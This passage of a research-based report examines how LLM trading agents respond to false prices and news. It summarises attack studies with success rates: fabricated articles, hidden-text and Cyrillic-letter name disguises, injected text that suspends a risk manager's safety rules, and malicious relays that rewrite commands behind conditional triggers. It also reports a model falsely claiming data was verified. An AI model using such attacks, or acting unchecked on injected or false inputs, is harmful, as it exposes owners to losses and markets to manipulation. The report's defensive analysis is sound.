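| GPT-5 | 43% | 60% | 40% | 45% |

According to Wang and Saxena, GPT-4o ignored the fake indicators because they contradicted the real ones in its input. It had nothing to check the reported arrest against, and that attack still succeeded in 93% of trials. A model would also have nothing to check an altered quote against if a relay or server replaced the market snapshot itself, because the true figures would no longer be in its input.

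GPT-5 resisted the breaking news better than either of the older models but followed the fake indicators more often. Each figure for the indicators comes from only 15 trials. GPT-5's answers can also vary between identical requests, and Wang and Saxena report no control runs for it like the 150 they made with GPT-4o-mini, so part of its 45% may be ordinary variation. The results give no reason to expect a newer model to be safer against every kind of false information, but they are too few to rank the models.

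The way a test presents false information can also make a model look safer than it is. In the main experiments, the false item came at the end of the input under a label that marked it as adversarial. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 never changed its decision under these conditions. When the researchers put the same text at the top of the feed as an ordinary headline, it changed its decision in 46% of trials. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 34% to 60%. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite changed their decisions about 70% of the time either way. This test used three stocks and the 12 items that had worked best on GPT-4o-mini, so the rates apply to selected attacks, not to false news in general.

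A false quote would normally have the same format as a true one and no warning label, so the unlabelled results better show how a model treats false data in practice.

### Why another study found lower rates

*Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (Na, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower success rates for false news. The trading system tested divides the work among several agents: analysts read prices, news and social media, researchers argue for and against buying, a trader proposes a decision, and a risk manager makes the final one. The test covered Bitcoin and four large US stocks on 61 trading days in early 2026, and the main agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Replacing 10% of the news articles with fabricated ones succeeded in 22% of cases when the attacker wanted the system to sell and in 19% when the attacker wanted it to buy.

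Part of the gap comes from the definition of success. Wang and Saxena count any changed decision, whereas Na and colleagues count only changes to the decision the attacker wanted and leave out days on which the system would have made that decision anyway:

success rate = days changed to the target / days whose clean decision was not the target.

If an attacker wants an agent to sell, but the attack makes it buy when it would otherwise have held, Wang and Saxena would count a success, while Na and colleagues would count a failure. This difference in counting cannot explain the whole gap between their results, because in Wang and Saxena's tests with specific events such as takeover rumours, 87% of the changed decisions went in the intended direction.

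The number of agents probably matters more. Na and colleagues also gave the same inputs to a single GPT-4.1 agent and tried to make it buy, using false articles, commands hidden in social media posts and a hijacked market analysis. The attacks succeeded in 70% of cases, compared with 29% to 48% for four multi-agent arrangements. Wang and Saxena report that AutoRedTrader, a system that refines its misinformation using the victim's responses, reached a 27% success rate on Bitcoin data.

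The two studies' results also differ on planted commands. In Na and colleagues' tests, commands hidden in social media posts succeeded in 24% to 30% of cases, slightly more often than false articles, though the difference was not statistically significant. Wang and Saxena's finding that false facts worked much better than planted commands may therefore apply only to their agent and attacks. In both studies, false facts alone redirected a substantial share of decisions.

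### Whether several agents are safer than one

A team of agents can reduce the effect of a false report if its members compare the report with other evidence. Wang and Saxena tested three arrangements on eight stocks. In their tests, a single agent changed its decision in 75% of trials.

In the arrangement that best resisted the false report, three analysts separately examined the company's finances, technical indicators and market sentiment. A fourth agent combined their reports, and a trader acted on the summary. Only 9% of decisions changed. The rate fell to 28% when a news analyst reported to a risk evaluator, who reported to the trader. It stayed at 74% when three analysts debated for two rounds before the trader decided. Repetition during the debate made the false report look like a consensus.

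The false report appeared in the messages between agents in every run of all three arrangements. In the successful teams, the trader received a cautious summary and declined to act on the report, although the team had not filtered it out.

Na and colleagues found no arrangement that protected against every attack. In one arrangement, three analysts voted and the majority decided. With GPT-4.1, false news made this system sell in under 1% of cases but buy in 44%. On about 45% of the relevant days, at least one of the two unaffected analysts already favoured buying, so one misled analyst was enough to create a majority. With Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, false news made the system sell in 4% of cases and buy in 43%.

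Access to the last agent in the chain matters more than how the others are arranged. When Na and colleagues added text to the risk manager's input that suspended its safety rules, they got the decision they wanted in 96% to 99% of cases. The analysts' and researchers' work had no effect because the system did not check the risk manager's decision.

Neither study tested whether a team of agents would catch a false price, and it might not. Wang and Saxena's three analysts could reduce the effect of a false headline because they shared a true market snapshot. If that snapshot contained the false price, all three would start from the same wrong number. More agents would help only if some of them got the price from a different source.

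### How much money the changed decisions cost

A high attack success rate does not necessarily mean a large loss. *Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov, 2026) measured the financial effect directly. In the system it tested, a language model identifies the company in each headline and scores the headline as good or bad news. Ordinary code then combines the score with a price forecast and makes the trade, so the system is not a trading agent in the strict sense. Without an attack, it gained 19.22% over a 14-month replay with $1 million and ten large US stocks.

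The researchers altered the headlines about one stock on one day and repeated the replay for every combination of stock and day. One method replaced letters in the company's name with identical-looking Cyrillic letters. The main model, FinBERT, then failed to recognise the company in 99% of headlines, so the system ignored that news. The other method added the words "losses and layoffs" as text that web browsers hide from readers but that still reaches the model. Three widely used programs for collecting web pages do not remove such text.

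The first method reduced the final return by an average of 3.67 percentage points and the second by 3.18. The worst case for both was Tesla on February 28, 2024, which reduced the return by 17.7 points, or about $177,000. Rizvani and colleagues call this a loss of annual return in their summary, but their tests measure the total return over 14 months. In the best case for the owner, altering Nvidia's headlines the next day raised the return by 4.58 points.

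One day of false news can have such a large effect because it changes how much cash is available for every later trade in the replay. Both extreme cases fall in the first month of the test, so the differences had more than a year to build up. Tesla's 17.7 points therefore reflect an unlucky sequence of trades, not the typical damage from a false headline.

The choice of model mattered more here than in Wang and Saxena's tests. With Cyrillic letters in the company's name, the average change in return, up or down, was 4.5 points for FinBERT, 2.0 for GPT-5 and 0.5 for o3, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model. o3 often recognised the disguised name. A disguised letter is easier to detect than an ordinary false sentence or number, which has no visible defect.

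The other studies also found that attacks can change an agent's decisions without losing money. In a test with $100,000 accounts, Na and colleagues changed one day's decision at a time and measured the effect on the final balance. Attacks on the risk manager changed 97% of decisions, but the median successful attack lost no money, and the average loss was $43 per attempt. The accounts could not sell short, so an order to sell had no effect when the account held no shares. False news articles changed about 20% of decisions and raised the final balance by $4 on average.

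A sustained attack did more damage. With clean data, the voting system had beaten a buy-and-hold strategy by 12.3 percentage points. It lost nearly all of that advantage when the feed contained false articles throughout the three months.

Wang and Saxena ran a similar campaign for two months on six stocks. The attacker chose the direction of the trades, but the owner's gain or loss depended on the market. False reports that encouraged buying left $10,000 accounts $1,309 richer on average than without the attack, mainly because one of the stocks, the chipmaker Micron, rose strongly. Those accounts also had deeper temporary losses. False reports that encouraged selling cost an average of $309.

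Rizvani and colleagues point out that their system still made a profit after the average attack, so an owner who watched only the balance would have had little reason to suspect anything. Comparing each price or headline the agent used with the provider's original would reveal an alteration even in a profitable month.

### When stable results come from not trading

An agent can also appear resistant to false prices because it hardly trades. *TraderBench* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on four versions of historical cryptocurrency prices. The first was unchanged. The second contained random price errors with a standard deviation of 2% and false jumps in trading volume. The third added misleading trends, and the fourth planted false signals aimed at common trading strategies. A score from 0 to 100 combined the agent's total return, its return relative to risk, its share of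 winning trades and its largest temporary loss.

Seven of the 12 models scored between 32 and 34 on all four versions, and their scores on the clean prices and the most hostile ones differed by less than one point. Yuan and colleagues suspect that these models made very few trades or bought once and held on, rather than resisting the false prices. An agent that keeps all its money in cash ends with the same amount whatever prices it sees. An agent that buys on the first day and never trades again is also hard to mislead, because a later false signal does not lead to an order. This explanation is an inference from the flat scores, and counting each model's trades would test it more directly.

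The other five models traded more actively. Gemma3-27B, a Google model that anyone can download, scored highest on clean prices, at 62.7. Its score fell to 34.2 when the prices had random errors of 2%, about the same as the models that seemed to do little, because the signals that had earned its high score no longer worked. GPT-4o scored higher on the most hostile prices (49.1) than on the clean ones (43.1).

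OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 all scored about 47 and varied by less than 2.5 points. Yuan and colleagues interpret this as a stable strategy that does involve trading. This is the most encouraging result for recent models, but the crypto part of the benchmark has only six tasks and measures trading results over a whole price series, not whether a model would reject one false quote.

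The most recent models in these five studies are GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and their makers have since released stronger ones. TradeTrap is the only study in which a compromised server sent false quotes to an agent that then placed orders, and it does not name the agent's model. None of the five studies measured how often a named, current model buys or sells on a quote that is wrong by only a few percent.

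## Whether agents notice that a tool output is false

A false price quote is an example of what researchers call a silent error, in which a tool returns wrong content in the expected format and without an error message. Since 2024, several groups outside finance have planted silent errors in calculators, databases and shopping systems to measure how often language models notice them.

### From a broken calculator to multi-step tasks

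Sun, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Tools Fail*, gave five models 300 arithmetic problems, each with a wrong calculator answer. They created the wrong answers by replacing a digit, adding or removing digits, or flipping the sign. The models often copied the wrong answer and made up a justification for it, and some did much worse than without a calculator.

A short warning that the calculator could be wrong helped the weaker models most. OpenAI's GPT-3.5, when asked to reason step by step, solved 46% of the problems without the warning and 81% with it. GPT-4 improved from 86% to 89%. In a second test, the models only had to accept or reject the calculator's answer, which was correct half the time. GPT-4 judged 92% of the answers correctly without any warning. When warned, smaller models also began to reject many correct answers.

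The models caught errors more easily in problems they could solve themselves. That advantage does not apply to prices, because a trading agent cannot calculate what a stock is trading at.

Three studies tested agents in the middle of longer tasks. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) ran six models through 24 tasks, some of which used a simulated trading interface, and planted one fault per run. *RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) stopped recorded e-commerce workflows at 167 points, inserted a correct value, a plausible wrong value or an explicit error, and had ten models finish the tasks. *When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) used 118 small data-analysis tasks, such as finding the store with the highest revenue, and changed what the tool returned but left the underlying table intact.

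| Study | Silent error | What the study counted | With the silent error | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | A number moved by 20–60%, a missing list item or a replaced field | Runs in which the agent treated the result as a problem | 59% | 91% with an explicit error, 27% with no fault |
| Zhang and colleagues | A wrong category, item or value | Runs in which the agent named the problem and acted on it | 21–34%, depending on the model | 47–59% with an explicit error |
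| Tao and Yin | A wrong amount, a swapped label or an outdated description | Correct final answers | 59–67%, depending on the agent software | 92–99% with true data |

The 59% in Kraishan's study overstates how well agents notice false data. Agents also reported a problem in 27% of the runs in which the tool had worked correctly, so the silent error raised the rate by only 32 percentage points. The altered numbers were also at least 20% off, far more than an attacker needs. However, Kraishan relied on what the agents wrote, so an agent that had doubts but did not mention them counted as having missed the error.

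Zhang and colleagues' rates are lower partly because they also required an agent to do something about the problem. Their ten models completed 72–83% of the tasks when the values were correct and 28–40% when there were silent errors. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did best, noticing 34% of the errors and completing 40% of the tasks that contained them. Models noticed shifted numbers most often (34% of cases) and overly broad or narrow categories least often (10%).

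In Kraishan's tests, models that reason at length before answering noticed faults at a rate 9 points lower than ordinary models from the same developer. The comparison used three pairs of models, and only the Qwen pair showed a clear difference.

An error that an agent misses can also spread to later steps. In *PlanBench-XL* (2026), a test of long tasks with many tools, agents passed the false value into a later tool call in 42% of cases after a silent failure. They never did this when the tool returned an explicit error message. A trading agent does the same when it divides its budget by a false price and sends the resulting quantity to the order tool.

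### Warnings, second attempts and second tools

The warning that helped with the broken calculator did not help in a longer task. Kraishan told two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check briefly after every tool call whether the result was what they expected. They noticed 59.6% of the silent errors with this instruction and 60.6% without it. Kraishan suggests that Sun and colleagues' models had an easier task because they judged a single answer when asked, whereas an agent has to notice an error while carrying out a plan.

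Zhang and colleagues tried a more demanding instruction, which required three models to consider whether each tool result was trustworthy before using it. All three noticed more errors and called the original tool again more often, but they completed only slightly more tasks, and Claude Opus 4.8 completed no more than before.

In a test by Zhang and colleagues, calling the tool again mattered more than suspecting that its output was false. When a model noticed the error, it completed 66% of the tasks if it repeated the call and 39% if it did not. But the researchers had designed the test so that a repeated call could return the true value.

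Tao and Yin tested what happens when it does not. When they corrupted only the first relevant answer, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 89% of the tasks in one attempt. A second attempt with no instruction to check anything raised this to 100%, while a second attempt that explicitly checked the first answer reached only 90%. In a separate experiment on 24 tasks, they controlled the data available in the second attempt:

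| Data in the second attempt | Correct after a fresh start | Correct after reviewing the first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| True | 48 of 48 | 47 of 48 |
| Still false | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |

Asking again therefore helps against a one-off fault, such as a single bad record at the data provider, but not against a malicious relay or MCP server that changes every answer in the same way. Asking again also takes time. In Tao and Yin's main comparison, one attempt took 17 seconds on average and two took 34 to 40 seconds, long enough for a volatile price to move.

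Checking data with a different tool helps only if that tool can detect the fault. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents know when not to act, describes a case in which the data made no sense spatially, but Google's Gemini 3 Flash called a verification tool that could not check for this. The model then reported that the timestamps were verified and fully aligned. A trading agent could make the same mistake if it checked a false price with a tool that confirms only that the ticker exists.

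The closest evidence from finance is consistent with this. Tao and Yin cite a 2026 study by Wu and colleagues of agents that recommend investments. In that study, asking the model to verify its work or look for contaminated data did not reliably improve its recommendations.

### Why a plausible false price looks like a true one

If a stock closed at $100 yesterday, a false quote of $101 looks the same as a true one. A model that reads only the quote can't tell whether it is false, however capable the model is. For news, the only remedies Wang and Saxena see are checking a report's origin and comparing it with the agent's own market data. For prices, checking independent sources can also help.

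Probability makes the argument more precise. By Bayes' rule, after an agent reads a quote x,

odds that x is false = prior odds × P(x | false) / P(x | true).

P(x | false) is how often a quote x appears among false quotes, and P(x | true) is how often it appears among true ones. Suppose one quote in 1,000 is false, and the attacker chooses false prices that move about as much as real ones. A rise to $101 is then equally common in both groups, so the ratio of the two probabilities is 1 and the chance that the quote is false stays at one in 1,000. Rejecting all such quotes would mean rejecting 999 true ones for every false one.

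The result is different for a 60% overnight fall. If such a fall appears in one of 100,000 true quotes but in one of five false ones, it is 20,000 times as likely in a false quote, and the chance that the quote is false rises to about 95%. The argument therefore applies to false values chosen to look ordinary, and an attacker who wants to avoid detection will choose those.

Zhang and colleagues left outdated values out of their benchmark because an agent cannot recognise them without earlier or time-stamped evidence. A replayed quote is one such value.

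A plausible value can still contradict something else the agent knows. In one of Tao and Yin's examples, the tool returns the correct top revenue of $450,000 but attaches it to the wrong store. Checking the size of the amount would not catch the error, but checking the rows of the original table would. A trading agent can also check tool outputs against its own records. If it has bought 60 shares and sold none, a report that it owns none must be wrong.

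Ordinary code can check for such contradictions. In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) automatically derived rules from fault-free runs, such as that a field in the answer must repeat the value in the request, a price must be positive, or one amount must follow from another. In an audit on hard multi-step tasks, these rules flagged 80% of the silent errors and 1.4% of the correct results. An earlier version that checked only the format had caught 55% and raised false alarms on 18%.

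The first kind of rule would catch a quote for the wrong stock, provided the attacker had not relabelled it. A rule about amounts would catch a cash balance that does not match the agent's last purchase. None of the three kinds of rule would catch a price of 48.90 in place of 49.60. Detection also dropped from 80% to 46% for faults modelled on real incidents that fell outside the rules. Panthi and Abdelfattah did not test deliberately falsified tool outputs.

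An alarm is also of little use if the agent has no other tool to try. In Panthi and Abdelfattah's tests with four models, the alarms raised the share of completed tasks from 11% to 28%, but each alarm came with a list of other tools the agent could try. When they removed the list in a separate test, the gain disappeared.

### Range checks and their false alarms

A range check rejects any quote that differs from the previous close by more than a set percentage. It would have stopped the 61% fall in TradeTrap. Choosing the percentage is hard because real prices sometimes move a lot too.

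In an invented example, an agent requests one quote a day for each of 100 stocks over 250 trading days and receives 25,000 true quotes. Of these, 5,000 differ from the previous close by more than 2%, 500 by more than 5%, 50 by more than 10% and 5 by more than 20%. The agent also receives 100 false quotes, of which 20 each differ from the previous close by 1%, 4%, 8%, 15% and 60%.

| Limit | True quotes rejected (false alarms) | False quotes accepted (misses) | Share of rejected quotes that are false |
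|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5,000 | 20 | 1.6% |
| 5% | 500 | 40 | 11% |
| 10% | 50 | 60 | 44% |
| 20% | 5 | 80 | 80% |

With a 2% limit, the check raises 20 false alarms every trading day, and an owner would soon switch it off. With a 20% limit, it raises only five false alarms a year but misses four out of five false quotes. All the limits in the table catch the 60% errors, but none catches the 1% errors. An attacker who knows the limit can keep the error in a false quote just below it.

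The five false alarms at 20% are also the most expensive, because they come on days when a stock really crashes or soars. Wang and Saxena list falls of 25% at Meta after its third-quarter 2022 results and 26% at Intel after it cut its forecast in 2024. Suppose an agent owns 100 shares of a stock that closed at $100 and has instructions to sell below $90. After bad results the stock opens at $75, the check rejects the quote, and the agent keeps the shares. If the price then falls to $60, the false alarm has cost the owner $1,500.

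Separate limits for each stock reduce false alarms, since a small biotechnology company's share price normally moves more than a large food producer's. They help less on days with major news. According to Wang and Saxena, the share price of a small biotechnology company typically falls by 22% to 40% when the US drug regulator declines to approve its product. Stock splits also cause false alarms. When a company replaces each share with ten, the price drops by about 90% overnight but shareholders lose nothing, so the software has to adjust the previous close for the split.

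The check is more useful for limiting losses than for detecting false quotes. With a 5% limit, the agent in the earlier example, which spends $6,000, can overpay by at most $286 if the true price has not moved since the previous close. If the true price has fallen by 5% and the false quote shows a rise of 5%, the maximum is about $571.

When the software rejects a quote, it can hold back new purchases and look for the price elsewhere without assuming the quote is false. This reduces the harm from a false alarm. Sales need a separate rule, because waiting cost the owner $1,500 in the example.

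### Training against injected instructions

AI developers train models to ignore commands in web pages and tool outputs, treating such text as information and taking instructions only from the developer and user. This training can help when a false report also tells the agent what to do. One type of false report in Wang and Saxena's tests presented a one-sided selection of evidence and told the agent to decide on that evidence alone.

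Training a model to treat tool output as information rather than as commands does not protect it against a false price that comes without a command. The model will use the price as information.

Wang and Saxena attribute their low success rate for planted commands to the agent's trading goal, so it does not measure the effect of this training. They note that similar commands succeed at least 90% of the time against general-purpose models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fully resisted their false news only when the news carried a warning label, which suggests that the label, rather than the false claim, made the model cautious. They did not compare one model before and after such training, so its effect on how models respond to false facts remains unmeasured.

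Training models to doubt tool data more often would also make them reject more true data. *ToolFailBench* (2026) contains 750 tasks, some in finance, in which a tool returns a value that contradicts what the model is likely to remember, and the model is supposed to follow the tool. Trading agents constantly face this conflict because the prices in their models' training data are months or years old. An agent that trusted its memory over its tools would reject true quotes whenever a stock had moved far since its training.

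## What inspections and real incidents show

In the experiments described so far, the researchers supplied the false data themselves. Two research teams have since tested relays that anyone can sign up for, and one found operators who rewrite the traffic passing through their relays. Neither team looked for altered stock prices, so the evidence about false market data in everyday use comes mainly from incidents, most of which predate today's trading agents.

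### Relays that rewrote commands

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 428 relays that carry traffic between agents and language models. They bought access to 28 through Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify-hosted shops, and collected 400 free ones from public online communities. One paid relay (3.6%) and eight free ones (2%) inserted malicious code into the model's answers.

*Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) describes how the researchers tested each relay. They opened an account with it and sent a coding agent's traffic through it. The agent worked on realistic programming tasks in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps harmful code away from other systems. It ran every command the relay returned, while monitoring software checked for unexpected network connections, file changes and new processes. A second AI agent then reviewed the suspicious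 runs. The researchers counted a relay as malicious only if it had rewritten a command to run an attacker's code or install an attacker's software.

Such a change can be very small. In one attack that Liu and colleagues describe, the relay changes the package name in an install command from "requests" to "reqeusts", a package the attacker has published. The altered command still has the normal format, as does a price quote changed from 49.60 to 48.90.

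The researchers also sent access keys for Amazon's cloud service through the relays as bait. Someone later used keys that had passed through 17 of the free relays. In another case, someone emptied a crypto wallet that held less than $50 and whose private key the researchers had planted. Someone can steal a key without changing a message, so a signed response would neither prevent nor reveal the theft.

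Two of the free relays inserted code only under certain conditions. One did so only after the first 50 requests. The other did so only when an agent ran commands without asking its user and was working on a project in the programming languages Rust or Go. A short test would have missed both, and other relays may have had triggers that the researchers never set off, so the sample may contain more than the nine they found. An operator could target trading agents in the same way, because the list of tools an agent can call also passes through the relay in plain text.

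The sample represents the cheap, informal part of the relay market. Most of the relays came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and most of the free ones ran one of two open-source programs. The study left out corporate and invitation-only services. One malicious relay among 28 is also too few to estimate the rate precisely. Even if the 28 had been a random sample, the true share of malicious relays could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 18%.

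The tasks limit the result too. A relay that altered only share prices would have passed, because the agent requested none.

### Hidden relays and unchecked answers

Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* explains that relays often forward requests to other relays, and that the user sees only the first. A user who chooses an honest relay can therefore still depend on a dishonest one.

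Liu and colleagues set up poorly protected relays as decoys on 20 web domains and 20 internet addresses, and other people's relays began sending traffic through them. The decoys carried 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In 401 of these, the agent ran commands without asking for approval, so an altered command would have taken effect at once. The same would be true of a trading agent with permission to place orders on its own.

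Liu and colleagues connected four widely used agent programs, including Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, to a malicious relay they had built for laboratory tests. None checked whether a response had changed in transit. At least 99.6% of the altered commands arrived in a valid format, although a permission prompt or a sandbox could still have stopped them from running.

A program that inspected each answer for suspicious commands flagged 89% of plain substitutions but only 50% of those that swapped one package name for another. It also flagged 6.7% of harmless commands. These figures come from commands the researchers generated, and a false price would contain even fewer signs for such a program to detect.

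### A second relay study with a different result

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, found no inserted code in 3,332 answers from 20 relays that sell access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The relays were not a random sample, because most had to have an English-language site, accept payment by credit card or PayPal, and set a minimum deposit of no more than $15.

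The two results are compatible. If one in 28 paid relays tampers with answers, a sample of 20 will contain no such relay about 48% of the time. Wu and colleagues also sent separate, harmless requests with no planted keys and no long agent sessions, so a relay that tampers only when an agent is running on its own would not have been triggered. They therefore warn against combining their rates with those of earlier studies.

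They did find other discrepancies that matter to a trading agent:

- **Different answers:** Seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price gave measurably different answers from the official model, as did two of the ten that charged the same or more. The relay may have used another model, changed the instructions or reused stored answers. An owner who has tested an agent on one model may therefore be trading on the output of another.
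- **Forbidden tool calls:** Four relays returned tool calls although the request had disabled tools. None did so when the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later. A trading program that executed such a call could place an order nobody had asked for.
- **Unexplained input:** Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens, the word fragments used for billing, than the official service did for identical requests. The relay may have added text to the model's input or merely inflated the count. Wu and colleagues could not tell which.

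The difference between cheap and expensive relays could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The researchers tested 35 combinations of relay and model twice. Seven gained or lost a warning for different answers on the second test, so a relay that passes one test may fail the next.

### Protections missing from published trading agents

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena checked published research designs for protections against false data. They started with 127 papers and kept the 15 that described a distinct trading agent in enough detail to rate.

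| Protection against false sources | Designs that describe it |
|---|---|
| Records where each item came from | 0 |
| Requires a second source to confirm an item before acting | 0 |
| Combines inputs by a fixed method, such as voting or debate | 6 |
| Uses only selected or simulated data | 2 |
| None of these | 7 |

A zero in the table means no paper describes the protection, but a running system may still have it. The finer ratings in the audit are open to dispute, since a language model's separate ratings differed from the human reviewers' on 53% of them.

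Seven of the 15 designs have published code. Wang and Saxena audited it with help from Claude Sonnet 5.5, which examined each program three times. None of the seven programs enforces a stop-loss or a position limit outside the model. TradingAgents has a stop-loss field, but the model fills it in as part of a report. FinAgent contains a stop-loss strategy that the program never runs. The paper on QuantAgent describes a risk-monitoring agent and a stop-loss, but the published code contains neither.

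These gaps are less alarming because none of the seven programs can send an order to a broker. They produce recommendations or replay historical prices. The gaps become dangerous when someone connects the code to a brokerage account without adding limits. TradingAgents alone has more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, which indicates wide interest but doesn't measure how many people trade with it.

TradingAgents is also slow, typically taking more than 240 seconds to reach a decision in five timed runs of its fastest configuration. A quote that passed a five-second freshness check at the start would be about four minutes old when the order went out. The software would need to request and verify a new quote just before placing the order.

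Some of the programs have flaws that would let an attacker bypass a signature check. ContestTrade and FinRobot run code written by the model on the owner's computer without a sandbox, so a news item with hidden instructions could lead the model to write code that disables the check. FinMem and FinAgent store their memory in a file format that can run code when the program opens it, so anyone who can alter the file can take control of the agent.

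FinRobot can also leak its owner's access token for the data service. If it fails to download a company filing, it passes the model an error message that contains the token. If the owner reaches the model through a relay, the relay's operator would also receive the token.

### Whether providers sign their data

According to Crosley, Liu and colleagues found no major model provider that signs the tool calls its models produce, and no deployed way to sign them in MCP. That finding concerns what the model sends to the agent. The two relay studies and the audit of trading designs did not examine whether stock-data services, brokers or exchanges sign their prices, so there is no comparable finding for price data.

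Financial data services do have other security features that are easy to mistake for a signature on a price.

| Common feature | What it establishes | Why it does not protect a quote behind a relay |
|---|---|---|
| Access key | Which customer sent the request | It identifies the customer, not the origin of the answer |
| Signed request | The customer wrote the request or order | The signature does not cover the answer |
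| TLS certificate | The other end of the connection is the named server | The protected connection ends at the relay |
| Numbered messages | Whether a message is missing | Someone who changes the price can keep the number |

If a provider's documentation contains neither a public key nor a list of signed fields, the agent's software has nothing to check the quote against.

Some companies resell prices from other providers. If only the last company in the chain signs the quote, its signature also covers any mistake made earlier.

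### Where the data went wrong in six incidents

The following incidents took place between 2000 and 2025. In each, someone displayed false information, traded on it or used it for a payment. None involved a language model acting on a stock quote.

| Incident | Where the data went wrong | Who or what acted on it | Loss | Would a signature have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulex, 2000 | A press release service accepted a forgery | News organisations and investors | $2.2 billion in market value, recovered the same day | Yes, if Emulex had signed its releases and readers had checked |
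| Associated Press, 2013 | Hackers took over a Twitter account | Traders, probably including many computer programs | About $136 billion in market value, quickly recovered | Only with a key the hackers could not reach |
| Nasdaq, 2017 | Data companies passed on test prices as real | Finance websites | None reported | Only if it covered a label marking test data |
| Synthetix, 2019 | A data service reported a wrong exchange rate | Trading bots | Over $1 billion on paper, later reversed | No |
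| KLAYswap, 2022 | Hijacked internet routes led to a fake server | Users' browsers and crypto wallets | About $1.9 million | Yes, a signature on the downloaded script |
| npm, 2025 | Infected software changed payment addresses | People making crypto payments | Roughly $1,000 or less | Only if the check ran outside the infected software |

### Forged and hijacked news

Mark Jakob, a 23-year-old former employee of the press release service Internet Wire, carried out the Emulex hoax while facing a loss on a bet against the company's stock. He had sold 3,000 borrowed shares at about $80 each. According to the SEC (2000), the price then rose above $113, leaving him with a paper loss of more than $97,000. On August 24, 2000, he emailed Internet Wire under a false name and told it to publish a release on Emulex's behalf. The release claimed that the chief executive had resigned, that the SEC was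 investigating the company's accounts and that Emulex would report a loss instead of a profit.

Internet Wire published the release at 9:30 the next morning, but the shares crashed only after a news service ran a headline about it at 10:13. The price fell from $103.94 to $43.00 in the next 16 minutes. Nasdaq halted trading at 10:29, after Emulex told the exchange that the release was false. The shares closed at $105.75, but investors who had sold during the crash lost millions of dollars. Jakob made more than $241,000 by closing his bet and buying shares near the bottom. The SEC's *Defendant in Emulex Hoax Sentenced* (2001) records his 44-month prison sentence.

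Internet Wire's signature would not have exposed the hoax, because the company believed the release was genuine and would have signed it. Only Emulex's own signature would have helped, and the news service had 43 minutes to check it.

The Associated Press hoax unfolded much faster. The false message about explosions at the White House appeared at 1:07 p.m. on April 23, 2013, according to KQED. The Dow Jones index dropped 143 points, about 1%, and recovered quickly after the AP and the White House denied the report.

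It is uncertain how much of the selling came from computer programs. Dawn's *How a phony tweet and computer trades sank stocks* reports that most of the sellers were computers, while R&D World cautions that nobody knows for sure what caused the fall. Dawn also says investors sold $134 billion of shares. KQED, citing Reuters, gives a similar figure of $136.5 billion for the fall in the value of the whole S&P 500, and a much smaller volume of sales can cause a fall of that size.

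A separate AP signing key could have exposed the false message, provided the hackers did not have the key. MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013) reports that the takeover followed phishing attempts (deceptive messages meant to steal passwords) on the AP's corporate network. A signing key stored on that network would also have been at risk.

### How current models respond to the old hoaxes

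Both hoaxes still work on language models. Wang and Saxena gave three 2026 models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, a position of 300 shares and showed them each false report, attributed to its original source. All three sold the whole position every time they received the Emulex release, which had been edited to name another company. In the paper's simulated market, such sales caused a crash when enough agents made them.

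The AP message, with "the President" in place of "Barack Obama", made DeepSeek sell in 99% of decisions and Gemini in 96%. Luna almost always held its shares and usually replied that the report needed confirmation. Luna did not show this caution with the Emulex release, which arrived as a company announcement through a press release service.

With Obama's name restored, Gemini sold in only 28% of decisions. Most of its other answers mentioned the 2013 hack or called the message a hoax. Gemini apparently drew on its training data about the hack, and changing one name was enough to remove this protection. A model that rejects a famous hoax may therefore still act on a new one.

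### Test prices and a wrong exchange rate

On the evening of July 3, 2017, finance websites showed the shares of Apple, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other large companies all at $123.47, a price that came from test data. According to Finextra, Nasdaq said the UTP feed, which carries prices for Nasdaq-listed stocks, had sent the data as part of its normal process and other companies had "improperly propagated" it.

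The companies involved gave different accounts of the mistake. In BloombergQuint's *Nasdaq Stocks Show Wild Swings; Exchange Cites Third Parties* (2017), a Nasdaq spokesman blames Bloomberg and a few other data providers, while Google says its data supplier received the figures from Nasdaq. According to a report carried by MacSurfer, the market had closed three hours early for the holiday, and Nasdaq told recipients to delete every message sent after 5:16 p.m. Software that assumed the usual closing time could have mistaken the test messages for late trades, though none of these reports confirms this.

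Fortune (2017) reports that no trades took place at $123.47, but an agent that could trade after hours might have placed an order based on the false price. An agent told to sell after a 10% fall would have tried to sell if Amazon had appeared to lose most of its value.

An ordinary signature would not have prevented this, because the feed had sent the messages itself. A signature that also covered a label such as "test" would have helped, since a data company could not have dropped the label without invalidating the signature. A simple automated check could also have raised an alarm when a dozen unrelated stocks showed exactly the same price.

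In June 2019, trading bots acted on a false exchange rate at Synthetix, a crypto platform that issues tokens whose value follows currencies and other assets. One of the platform's data services had begun reporting a rate for the South Korean won that was 1,000 times too high. The bots, which were simple programs without a language model, exchanged tokens at this rate, and one made more than $1 billion on paper within an hour. Its owner agreed to reverse the trades in return for a reward.

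Synthetix received its rates through a price oracle, a service that delivers outside prices to programs on a blockchain. The oracle signed each update, as every sender of a blockchain transaction must, so the false rate arrived with a valid signature.

### Hijacked routes and infected software

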